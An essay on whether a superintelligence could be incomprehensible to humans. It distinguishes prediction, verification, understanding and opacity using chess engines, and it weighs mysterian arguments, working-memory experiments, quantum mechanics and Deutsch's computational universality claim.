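# Could a superintelligence be incomprehensible to humans, and can designers build capabilities they do not understand?

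## What would it mean for an intelligence to be incomprehensible?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Nobody has built one, but people have argued for decades about whether humans could understand it. Some writers hold that we could no more grasp its thoughts than a dog could grasp prime numbers. Others reply that people can grasp anything that has an explanation, given enough time and the right tools. A more practical dispute is about whether engineers can build abilities that they do not themselves understand. The word "understand" causes confusion in both disputes because it covers several different achievements, and a person can have one of them without the rest.

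### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His "ultraintelligent machine" could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later settled on the word "superintelligence". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect that far outstrips even the cleverest people in almost every field, and he counted wisdom, social skill and creativity in science among those fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

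Most people now use the definition of superintelligence from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system that far outdoes people in only one or a few domains, and counts a pocket calculator as one. A chess engine is also a savant, and people sometimes fail to follow its moves, so a system can be hard to understand while falling well short of superintelligence.

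*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for superintelligence than Bostrom did. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The standard specifies a date because people can do more with better tools. Without a cut-off, one could claim that humans can match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. Genewein and colleagues add that physics and the theory of computation would still limit such a system, so it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

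In his book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

These forms would exceed human understanding in different ways. If a mind ran a million times faster than ours, one day of its thinking would equal about 2,700 years of human thought. A person could follow any page of the transcript, but nobody could read all of it. A collective would also produce too much to follow, just as a large company does more than any employee can take in. A mind of higher quality might be incomprehensible in a deeper way. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter,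 compares the difference in quality to the gap between other animals and humans, or between people who lack a certain cognitive capacity and people who have it. The summary also notes that each form could eventually produce the others, so a mind that was only faster than ours might use its extra thinking time to design one of higher quality.

### Four questions about one chess move

Someone who complains of a machine that "we cannot understand it" may have any of these in mind:

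- a failure of prediction: nobody can say in advance what the machine will do or what result it will reach;
- a failure of verification: nobody can establish that the result is correct;
- a failure of understanding: nobody grasps why it works well enough to explain it and to say what would change if its parts changed;
- opacity: nobody can say how the machine produced the result, even with all its workings open to inspection.

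Chess is useful for distinguishing these. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes how engines usually work. The engine searches through candidate moves and possible replies, an evaluator scores each resulting position, and the engine plays the move with the best-scoring continuation. Scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. The engine also prints a "principal variation", the sequence of best moves it found for both sides.

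In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) imagines a chess engine that sacrifices its queen and justifies the move by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves. A spectator who plays worse than the engine probably could not have predicted the sacrifice, but she could have predicted with great confidence that the engine would win. Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination of doubt about a smarter agent's actions and confidence that they will serve its goal.

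Verification is much easier, because a forced mate is a finite claim. If the sacrifice is the first of the twelve moves, the defender gets eleven replies before mate. A checker has to cover every legal reply, but needs only one attacking move in answer to each. If the defender always has exactly one legal reply, there is a single line, and a club player can follow it on a board. With three legal replies at every turn, there are up to 3^11, or 177,147, lines. That is too many to work through on a board, but a short program that shares no code with the engine can check them easily.

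Suppose our spectator runs this program and every line ends in mate. She now knows that the sacrifice wins, but she may have no idea why. A strong player might tell her that the queen lures away the only piece guarding the king's back rank, and that the idea would fail if the king had a spare square to run to. This explanation would give her an understanding that the 177,147 lines do not. Yampolskiy treats a proof of correctness as the ideal form of explanation, which seems to me to merge knowing that the sacrifice wins with understanding why. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) starts from the same gap, since an engine's evaluation shows which move it ranks highest but not the chess ideas behind the ranking. The paper tests an explanation by checking whether its ideas carry over to continuations that weren't used to produce it, which is close to asking whether the explainer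 knows what would change if the position did.

Suppose instead that the engine gives up a pawn for an advantage that it scores at 60 centipawns, with no mate in view. Nobody can list all the lines needed to prove this move good, so people accept it because of the engine's record. The score is also a poor guide to what a human could do with the position. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measured how many viable alternatives a player faces along the principal variation. His measure, entropy, is low for forced sequences and high when there are several plausible moves at each step. Players below expert level mostly struggled with the high-entropy lines, especially where the score lay within 100 centipawns of equality, as it did in about two thirds of positions.

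*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) says that AlphaZero, a chess program from the laboratory DeepMind, plays moves "beyond the comprehension of the world's smartest humans", except in the empty sense that the move must win because the computer chose it. This is a claim about understanding rather than prediction, and it looks too strong as a generalization. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), grandmasters studied positions along with AlphaZero's solutions. They called some of the play "not natural", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". He would not have predicted the idea, but he understood enough of it to see that it was very nice. Other positions left the grandmasters unsure what to do, so their comments do not show that humans can understand all of AlphaZero's play.

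### Where the move comes from

Whether a move is opaque depends more on the engine than on the move. Deep Blue, the first engine to defeat a world champion, used a handcrafted evaluation function. Its builders had chosen the considerations themselves, so they could identify the terms that tipped a decision, even if nobody could retrace the whole search by hand. AlphaZero's evaluations came from a neural network, and nobody wrote down the considerations behind them.

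A neural network is a long calculation made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the total to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does, and a large network has billions of them.

Training sets a network's weights, which typically start as random values. A computer runs the network on an example, scores the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The score is called the objective. AlphaZero trained without human games, so its objective was based on games it played against itself. Its engineers chose the network's layout, the training procedure and the objective, but they did not tell it how to play chess well.

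An opaque system, in the sense used here, is one whose workings people can inspect but do not understand. Genewein and colleagues remark that we know the full algorithmic description of an artificial intelligence, which we do not for a brain. Having that description still falls far short of understanding it. Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A complete list of the weights would be accurate but would not help the applicant understand the decision. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be readable but could mislead, because the other 98 also contributed and might have reversed the decision. Rewriting the network as a gigantic tree of "if" statements would make it, in his phrase, "human-readable not human-understandable".

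Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable when no explanation of it can be both comprehensible and 100% accurate. A doctor's account of a fever would fail this very demanding standard because it leaves out nearly everything the patient's cells are doing, yet doctors understand fevers to a useful degree. To be useful, an account only has to be right about the things that would change the outcome. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings, are looking for accounts of this sort.

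### Theories that nobody can picture

Even "understanding why" has two parts, and a person can have one without the other. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish representational access, the ability to form an accurate theory of something, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of that theory. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube.

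People can work out the properties of a tesseract without picturing it. A square dragged through a third dimension sweeps out a cube, and a cube dragged through a fourth dimension sweeps out a tesseract. The tesseract has 16 corners, because the cube has 8 at the start of the motion and 8 at the end. Its 32 edges are the cube's 12 at the start, another 12 at the end, and one traced out by each of the 8 moving corners. The same reasoning gives 24 square faces. Mathematicians can also work out its symmetries, intersections and projections, but Boudry and colleagues doubt that even mathematicians can visualize a tesseract the way anyone can visualize a cube.

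Someone who has followed this argument can explain why a tesseract has 32 edges and say that a fifth dimension would double the corners again. By the ordinary test, she understands the tesseract even though she cannot imagine it. A lack of imaginative understanding is therefore a fairly mild limitation. Physicists have lived with it for a century, since quantum mechanics yields extremely accurate predictions but remains notoriously hard to make sense of. A lack of representational access would be far more serious. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this "cognitive closure", meaning that a kind of mind is unable in principle to reach the true theory of something. Boudry and colleagues object that his arguments often show only that people feel baffled.

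### Bare brains, scaffolded brains and the cost of going on

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish the limits of a bare brain from those of a scaffolded brain, which is extended by writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and collaborators. A scaffolded brain can detect ultraviolet light and model the planet's climate, which a bare brain cannot do. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community understands it collectively.

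This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from the limits of one unaided person. But if the tools may include any computer, they may include the superintelligence itself, and "humans with tools can understand anything" becomes trivially true. Genewein and colleagues faced the same problem when they fixed their human standard at 2010. A sensible restriction is that the people must end up able to give the explanation and answer questions about what would change, rather than just relay the machine's output. It is not obvious how much help this restriction allows, and much of the disagreement about incomprehensible minds depends on the answer.

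Boudry and colleagues think a limit to human inquiry is more likely to resemble a swamp than the wall people tend to imagine. Each further step would take more effort, without any particular step being impossible, whereas at a wall inquiry would proceed normally and then stop. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that every advance in science makes the next task harder.

Suppose the defender in the queen sacrifice has thirty legal replies at each of eleven turns. There are then up to 30^11, or about 1.8 × 10^16, lines to check. A person checking one line every second would need more than 500 million years, while a computer checking a billion every second would need about seven months. The task is the same in kind as checking 177,147 lines, so the limit is soft, but in practice a person with only a board needs a tool such as the computer to get past it.

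Yampolskiy predicts that humans will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores place people relative to one another, and nobody has a way to measure the IQ that a concept requires. He may be right that some concepts are beyond every human, but the IQ figure is not evidence for it.

### Possible minds and buildable ones

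Distinguishing the senses of "incomprehensible" leaves two questions. Could there be an intelligence whose best ideas no human could come to understand, given any amount of time and scaffolding? And could people build such an intelligence without understanding it? Answering one does not settle the other. An opaque machine might use ideas that people could learn quickly once someone had extracted them. Minds beyond all human comprehension might also be possible even if humans have no method that could build them.

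In 1965, I. J. Good thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and claimed only that his theory of the brain would make its behaviour "partly explicable". He expected earlier machines to create the later ones, and declined to guess what principles the later ones would use.

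## Does the evolutionary origin of human minds limit what they can understand?

People who think that some ideas lie beyond every human usually point to where human brains came from. Natural selection rewards results, much as the training of a neural network does, and it rewarded our ancestors for finding food and raising children rather than for doing physics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

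1. Human brains evolved by natural selection, which favours whatever helps an animal to survive and reproduce.
2. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection does not pay for mental capacity that brings no such benefit.
3. Our ancestors could survive and reproduce without understanding the deep structure of the universe.
4. Selection therefore gave us brains for our ancestors' practical problems and made no provision for anything else.
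5. So some truths probably lie beyond human understanding, as prime numbers lie beyond dogs.

If this is right, a machine with a mind built differently from ours might routinely work with those truths, and no explanation would help us follow its reasoning.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan called the people who argue this way the "new mysterians". They disagree about how much of the argument they need. Several also want to conclude that some truths *must* lie beyond us, but the five steps support at most the claim that some probably do.

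### Why biology might close off some truths

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks that limits on human understanding follow directly from modern biology. Boudry and colleagues report that he calls their existence a "truism". In his view, people can do science because they have an innate "science forming faculty", and a biological faculty that makes some achievements possible will put others out of reach. He distinguishes problems, which we could in principle solve, from mysteries, which we could not. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) gives the mechanism of heredity as an example of a problem. Nobody could explain it before Crick and Watson's work on DNA, but it was always solvable in principle.

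Chomsky models his argument on his own theory of language. He argued that children hear too little speech to infer the rules of their language from it, so they must start with an innate "universal grammar". This grammar lets them pick up any human language but would keep them from picking up one with a radically different structure. Similarly, theories we would never reach might be obvious to alien scientists with a different science-forming faculty. But the analogy is imperfect, because a linguist might be able to write down the rules of a language that no child could absorb by listening, and use them to work out sentences. Chomsky doesn't claim to know which of today's unsolved questions are mysteries, so his position is hard to refute. For the same reason, we can't use it to determine whether a particular idea of a machine's would be beyond us.

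The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for limits on understanding without appealing to evolution. He held that any mind that can learn must have some structure of its own, and that this structure restricts which beliefs it can hold, so there are thoughts it cannot think. He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as "just incoherent". If he was right, there would be thoughts that a superintelligence couldn't think either, though perhaps different ones from those we can't think. Fodor also believed that our basic concepts are innate and that we form new ones only by combining them, so we have no guarantee that we have or can form the concepts we need for true science.

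Vlerick accepts that the mind's structure constrains it, but he denies that a limit on *how* a mind represents the world must also be a limit on *what* it can represent. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other can't think in coordinates, but it can represent the same locations by dividing an area into frames and each frame into smaller frames. If it splits a square into quarters ten times over, it locates a point to within about a thousandth of the square's side.

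This counters Fodor's claim that closure *follows* from structure, but it doesn't show that a substitute always exists. A substitute can also be much harder to use. For example, Roman numerals can represent the same whole numbers as ours, but long division is more difficult with them.

McGinn went further than Chomsky and Fodor by naming the mysteries, which include free will, the self, and how brains give rise to consciousness. He says that we are cognitively closed to the answers because our ways of forming concepts cannot lead us to understand them. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that the obstacle has to lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe isn't cognitive closure, because a cleverer creature on Earth would see no further. If nature contains real chance, our inability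 to predict the outcomes isn't closure either, since even a godlike mind could not predict them. A failure that came only from a lack of money or interest also wouldn't count.

McGinn proposed a conjecture called CALM, for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", to explain why our minds would be closed to an understanding of consciousness. He thinks that people understand a subject by breaking it into simple elements and finding the laws by which they combine. Physics does this with matter, linguistics with words and grammar, and geometry with lines and planes. Consciousness, he says, does not break down in this way, so no theory that we can grasp will explain it. The psychologist Steven Pinker is somewhat sympathetic to this view, and suggests that the classic puzzles of philosophy have a "holistic" character that doesn't suit a mind whose power comes from combining parts.

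Vlerick replies that sciences driven by statistics, such as epidemiology and climate science, don't fit the CALM pattern. Climate science seems a poor counterexample, because climate models divide the atmosphere into cells and apply physical laws to each one. Large neural networks give a better reason to doubt that CALM marks the limit of what we can understand. They consist of simple units that combine by known rules, so they fit the pattern about as well as anything could, yet people still don't understand them. This probably has more to do with the number of parts than with any mismatch between the networks and our style of thought.

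Pinker's own main argument, which the numbered steps follow most closely, is that selection tends to produce solutions that are quick and good enough for the immediate surroundings. If our ancestors could spread their genes without understanding the universe at large, it would have been wasteful to give them the brainpower for it. Pinker asks why we should have expected such a mind "to grasp all truths". The question is fair, but lacking a reason to expect complete understanding doesn't give us a reason to expect a particular gap. Humans can understand calculus, for example, even though our ancestors had no need of it.

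### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was worrying about this question by about 1870. He thought that people in societies without written mathematics had brains nearly as good as a philosopher's, but that their way of life required brains only slightly better than an ape's. Because natural selection cannot produce an organ before it is needed, Wallace concluded that some higher intelligence must have guided human evolution.

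Few biologists accepted his solution, but the puzzle remained. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* still describes human intelligence as going far beyond the needs of a savannah habitat, and proposes mate choice as the explanation.

Wallace's puzzle challenges the economy argument. If selection never produces unused capacity, and nobody on the savannah used mathematics, then we should be unable to do mathematics. Since we can, either selection sometimes produces unused capacity, or our ancestors used the same capacity for something else.

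Pinker himself took the second option in a 2010 paper on what he and others call the cognitive niche. A niche is the environment a species adapts to and the way it survives there. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarizes the idea. Humans cope with a wider range of environments than other animals mainly by thinking, and selection favoured "improvisational intelligence" because the benefits of its many solutions outweighed the burden of maintaining it. Someone who designs a trap has to reason about an animal that isn't there yet and a mechanism that doesn't exist yet. The meat that traps provided could be enough for selection to favour this ability. Pinker added that people can use metaphor to apply their faculties for handling objects, space and other people to abstract subjects, and can combine the results. The number line, for example, treats numbers as places along a path.

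Schools and notation probably account for much of human mathematical ability. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* proposes that people build stable, information-rich surroundings, and that growing up in them gives people abilities such as reading and mathematics. Evolution would then have needed to make only small changes to a mind much like a chimpanzee's, in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention. On this account, mathematical ability lies partly outside the brain.

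Pinker's two positions are compatible. A general ability to improvise will extend to subjects that had nothing to do with its origin, but not necessarily to all of them. Even so, this greatly weakens the inference from "our ancestors didn't need it" to "we can't do it", because we can infer very little about what a flexible ability can do from the tasks it evolved for.

Some philosophers have drawn an optimistic conclusion from the same evolutionary facts. Nicholas Rescher argued that a world in which evolution produces intelligent creatures must be intelligible, because a big brain uses a lot of energy and would not have evolved unless it helped its owner make sense of things. This seems right about the parts of the world our ancestors dealt with, such as stones, weather, prey and one another. It gives us much less reason to think we can understand electrons, which our ancestors did not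 need to understand to survive. Vlerick and Boudry themselves say that we should not expect our evolved intuitions to track the fundamental structure of the world. Our evolutionary origin is therefore a reason to expect that we can understand some of the world, but it gives us no reason to expect that we can understand everything, and we can't infer from it where the limit lies.

### How much a bare brain can relate at once

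Psychologists have measured one limit fairly directly. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others.

The problems used made-up data on everyday topics, including cakes. Suppose tasters score cakes out of ten. They give fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen chocolate cake 5, so they prefer fresh by 1 point. They give fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4, so they prefer fresh by 4 points. The preference for fresh cake is 3 points larger for carrot than for chocolate, which is a two-way interaction. Now suppose those cakes were plain, and that with iced cakes the preference is only 1 point larger for carrot. Icing has cut the difference between flavours by 2 points, which is a three-way interaction. A fourth variable, such as fat content, might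 change the effect of icing on the effect of flavour on the preference for fresh cake. Most readers will already find that last sentence hard to hold in mind.

Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars in the graph, from 4 for a two-way interaction to 8 for a three-way one and 16 for a four-way one. Participants saw the bars with an incomplete verbal description and had to fill in the description so that it matched the graph. To make sure they weren't simply measuring how much people had to read, Halford and colleagues compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also has 8 bars, and a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

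The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford, the psychologist who led the work, warned that a worker who goes over the limit may slip into a simplified version of the task that leaves out some variables, and so make the wrong decision. The worker might not notice the mistake.

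A later study, *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, reports scores on a different task with a similar purpose. It gave 215 students small grids in which each of four shapes may appear only once in every row and column, and asked which shape belonged in a marked cell. Students got 96% right when they needed to consider a single row or column, 90% when they needed one row and one column together, and 60% when they had to combine several rows and columns. Guessing among four shapes would give 25%, so performance at the hardest level was poor but well above chance. (They also had at most 12 seconds to look at each grid, and more time might have helped.)

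Some of the grids required students to work out an intermediate answer first and remember it. This increased their time from about 5.9 seconds to 8.4 on average, but made no significant difference to their accuracy. So an extra step seems to be much less of a problem than an extra relation that people must consider at once.

The limit depends on the person and on the method of counting. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things at once, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Research on working memory, the short-term store that people use while thinking, gives similar but less settled figures. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults, while *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares a four-unit model with a rival seven-unit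 one. These numbers don't look like limits on thought in general. Since the number of things people can relate grows between early childhood and adulthood, a machine that could relate forty doesn't seem absurd.

Halford concluded from his result that four dimensions are the most humans can conceive of, and that we would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world. But the argument that gave the tesseract 16 corners and 32 edges also works one dimension up, and following it doesn't require relating five variables at once. A five-dimensional cube has 32 corners and 80 edges: 32 edges from the start of the motion, 32 from the end, and one traced by each of the 16 moving corners.

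The same goes for the cake example. A five-way interaction has 32 bars. Anyone with a pencil can subtract the bars in pairs to get 16 differences, then subtract those in pairs to get 8, then 4, 2 and finally 1. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. They can also predict how a change in the data would affect the result: raising any one bar by a point moves the final answer by exactly one point, up or down. They therefore understand a good deal about an interaction that they can't take in unaided.

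Psychologists call the pencil method segmentation, which means splitting a task into parts and doing them in turn. People also get round the limit by chunking, or packing several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which relates distance to time, but a driver can read it as the position of a single pointer on a dial. While she thinks of speed as a pointer position, she temporarily can't see how it depends on distance and time. If somebody had to chunk a theory many layers deep before she could hold it in mind, she could use each layer fluently and still never see all of the connections together.

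Halford's experiment is therefore good evidence of how much an unaided brain can relate at once, even in people with relevant training. The task was designed to be hard to split up, which is the right way to measure that limit, but it means we can learn little from the experiment about people who are free to split problems up.

### What tools change

Vlerick's main complaint is that the mysterians judge human understanding by the unaided brain. McGinn compared our mental skills to our physical ones, saying that we walk easily, swim with effort, and shouldn't attempt to fly. Vlerick points out that we do fly, in aeroplanes, and an estimate of what humans can understand should likewise include what they can understand with tools.

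McGinn could answer that more reasoning power wouldn't help us understand consciousness, because the problem is the kind of reasoning we can do rather than the amount. Vlerick responds that tools such as mathematics change how we reason as well as how much reasoning we can do. Kant argued that the human mind could only conceive of space and time as independent and absolute. If that were true even of people with tools, Einstein could not have conceived of relativity.

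Boudry and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago to assess what humans could come to understand. The aliens observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and predict that humans will never grasp curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet physicists now teach curved space-time to students. The aliens were wrong because they considered only the brain and ignored the external supports for thinking that people would build.

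This argument is effective against anyone who infers permanent limits from anatomy. It is weaker as evidence that no limits exist, because it uses only cases in which people succeeded. If some truths were beyond us, they probably wouldn't appear in the history of science as recorded failures, and we might never notice them. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who worries that there may be concepts crucial to physics of which we are as unaware as a monkey is of Darwinism.

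The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. Boudry and colleagues say that a mysterian should demonstrate that no possible combination of mental aids, including ones not yet invented, would bring us any closer to solving the supposed mystery. Nobody could demonstrate that, so a mysterian's failure to do so tells us little. The demand is still fair to McGinn, because he claims to know that particular questions are hopeless. To know that, he would need to know more about consciousness, the human mind, and why the two don't match than his own theory allows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett adds that anyone who states a question clearly enough to call it unanswerable has already begun the inquiry that might answer it. Neither objection applies to someone who says only that there are probably some truths we will never reach, and that we can't name them.

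### Grasping a theory and reaching it

Vlerick and Boudry also argue that McGinn confuses two senses of "understand", grasping a theory intuitively and having the theory at all. He infers that people cannot reach the true theory of consciousness from the fact that they cannot make sense of how consciousness could arise from the brain: the idea seems "eerie", and "the head spins". The tesseract shows that people can have a theory without grasping it intuitively.

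An intuitive grasp of a theory also doesn't guarantee that it is true. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, is wrong, though it makes good sense to anyone who studies it. McGinn accepts this, but he overlooks correct theories that make no intuitive sense to anybody. He infers directly from our bewilderment that we can't reach the theory. Yet he allows that physicists have reached extremely counterintuitive theories, so he can't consistently treat bewilderment as proof of closure.

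People might be incapable of discovering a theory but able to grasp it once someone explains it to them. Many of us learned calculus at school, though most of us could never have invented it. Vlerick and Boudry do not list this combination. They mention a true theory being "magically presented" to us only to describe one that we couldn't grasp even then. The combination would become important with a superintelligence, because a machine that does better science than we do could present us with theories we couldn't have discovered. Even a sound argument that human brains could never discover some theory would therefore not show that we couldn't learn it.

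### Quantum mechanics as a test

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, is the best real example of a theory that people have but struggle to grasp. Richard Feynman, a leading expert on it, said that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues find it curious that the mysterians haven't made more use of this example.

A small calculation shows the strangeness of quantum mechanics. The theory assigns each way an event could happen a number called an amplitude. To find the probability of the event, a physicist adds the amplitudes and squares the size of the total. Amplitudes are complex numbers, which have a direction (physicists say a "phase") as well as a size. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two paths, each with an amplitude of size 1/2. With only one path open, the probability of detection is (1/2)², or 1/4. With both open, the particle always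 arrives if the amplitudes point the same way, because the total has size 1, and never arrives if they point opposite ways, because the total is 0. When they point opposite ways, blocking one path *raises* the probability of detection from 0 to 1/4, whereas common sense suggests that it would lower the probability from 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2, to 1/4.

A student can learn this in an afternoon. She can then predict the results of new arrangements, such as shifting a phase or closing a path. But she can't picture a particle arriving somewhere more often because it has fewer ways to get there.

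Physicists have no agreed picture to give her. The usual version of the theory describes a state as a vector, a kind of arrow in an abstract space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Another version replaces amplitudes with "Wigner functions", which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. Both versions predict the same measurements. Boudry and colleagues say physicists don't even try to agree on which one shows what a quantum state is "really" like.

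Even so, physicists get better at thinking about it. They begin with metaphors. Students first picture the atom as a miniature solar system, learn where that picture fails, then do the same with Niels Bohr's improved version. Metaphors can also build on one another. The solar system was itself once hard to understand, and Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

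Some ideas that seem mysterious can be explained by facts people already know from elsewhere. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the spread in a particle's position multiplied by the spread in its momentum is always at least ħ/2, where ħ is a very small constant of nature. A similar rule holds for any wave, because a short pulse has to contain a broad mixture of wavelengths. If k is the number of waves per unit of length multiplied by 2π, then the spread in position multiplied by the spread in k is at least 1/2. Quantum mechanics adds that momentum equals ħ times k. Multiplying both sides of the wave rule by ħ then gives Heisenberg's principle, so someone who understands waves already has most of the explanation.

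With enough practice, experts can often estimate the result of a calculation before doing it, or sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. They still need the mathematics. Boudry and colleagues take this as a case where understanding is hard to reach rather than impossible. They also quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who notes that the ideas of a moving Earth and deadly microbes once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

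McCauley's comparison may be too hopeful, because a moving Earth is easy enough to picture once someone gets used to the idea. Quantum mechanics is still a serious problem for anyone who concludes that a baffling theory is out of reach. But it is a much less direct guide to what a superintelligence might produce, because humans built the theory over decades, in steps that some human could take, and kept the versions they could teach. A machine's theory need not develop that way.

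### Could science outrun human understanding?

The scaffolding reply is optimistic in tone, but Boudry and colleagues allow that in future only a few people, "and eventually no-one at all", might understand some scientific theories. They criticize Chomsky for overlooking the possibility that science could progress beyond human comprehension. They think mysterians who retreat to this weaker claim make their position "far less interesting", because physics has already made the situation familiar.

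It may be less interesting as a claim about where science ends, but it could matter a great deal to people who have to deal with a superintelligence, depending on what they would be missing. If they lacked only the intuitive grasp, they would be like the student with her two paths, who can explain the result and say what would change it. Engineers build reliable devices with that much understanding.

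It would be worse if nobody could give the explanation either. Physicists seem to understand the discovery of the Higgs boson collectively, because somebody can explain each detail and those people can question one another. If most parts of a theory were inside computers and no person could explain them, the community might still have an accurate theory in some sense, and its predictions might still come true. But the community would no longer understand the theory in the sense that matters when something goes wrong. The scaffolding reply doesn't rule this out, because it gives good reasons to think that inquiry can continue, which would be true even if humans had stopped following it.

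Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals' minds may resemble an adding machine, whose fixed design limits it to certain sums, while human thought, aided by its tools, may resemble a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that people are "universal explainers" who can create and understand any possible explanation. If either view is right, it hardly matters what our ancestors needed to understand, because a universal machine can do the same things whatever it was first built for.

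## Does the theory of computation show what humans can or cannot understand?

Deutsch bases his claim on the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what machines can do by following rules. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than we do, but we could understand any idea it had. People who believe the opposite cite theorems from the same theory about what no program can do. The theorems are sound, but both sides overestimate how much we can learn from them about human understanding.

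### What makes a computer universal

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works much as a clerk does with pencil and paper. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and it reads one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which rule comes next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, it needs only two rules. The first moves it right past the strokes, and the second writes a stroke in the first blank square and stops the machine.

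Each table solves one kind of problem, but Turing discovered a single table that can do the work of all the others. When the tape of this "universal" machine contains another machine's table, followed by the data, the universal machine carries out the other machine's steps one by one. Modern computers have limited memory but are otherwise universal in the same way, which is why a laptop can run a chess engine without any change to its circuits.

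A universal computer needs only simple parts. One simple circuit, called NAND, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Feeding the same signal into both inputs reverses the signal, which gives NOT. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND, and a NAND with a NOT on each input gives OR. Engineers can build arithmetic out of these circuits. With enough memory and a way to repeat steps, the result can run any program. Computers that meet these requirements differ in speed and storage, but with enough time and memory they can all do the same calculations.

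### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), applies this to minds. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. So "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, and he expects technology to equalize both. (An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, which for Deutsch means a program that can create new explanations.)

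Deutsch gives a fuller version of the argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Half of the argument concerns hardware. Deutsch says that brains are universal computers, so only speed and memory restrict the programs we can run. Some of those programs would still take us longer than the age of the universe to finish, such as those for some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities.

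Martin Rees worries that some concepts are beyond us. He could still be right if those concepts required a special part that our brains lack. Deutsch replies that such a part could only be another computer. It would receive signals from the cells around it and send signals back, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job. Someone born without the part needed for love or mathematical insight could gain the ability by adding the device.

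The other half of Deutsch's argument, about software, draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticizing their guesses. Deutsch infers that anything that creates explanations, biological or artificial, must do so in fundamentally this way, so a superintelligence would have no higher kind of thinking available to it. Chess engines don't think in this sense. According to Deutsch, programmers have improved them since 1948 by focusing their search ever more narrowly on promising lines of play, whereas a real thinker could get bored with chess and invent another game.

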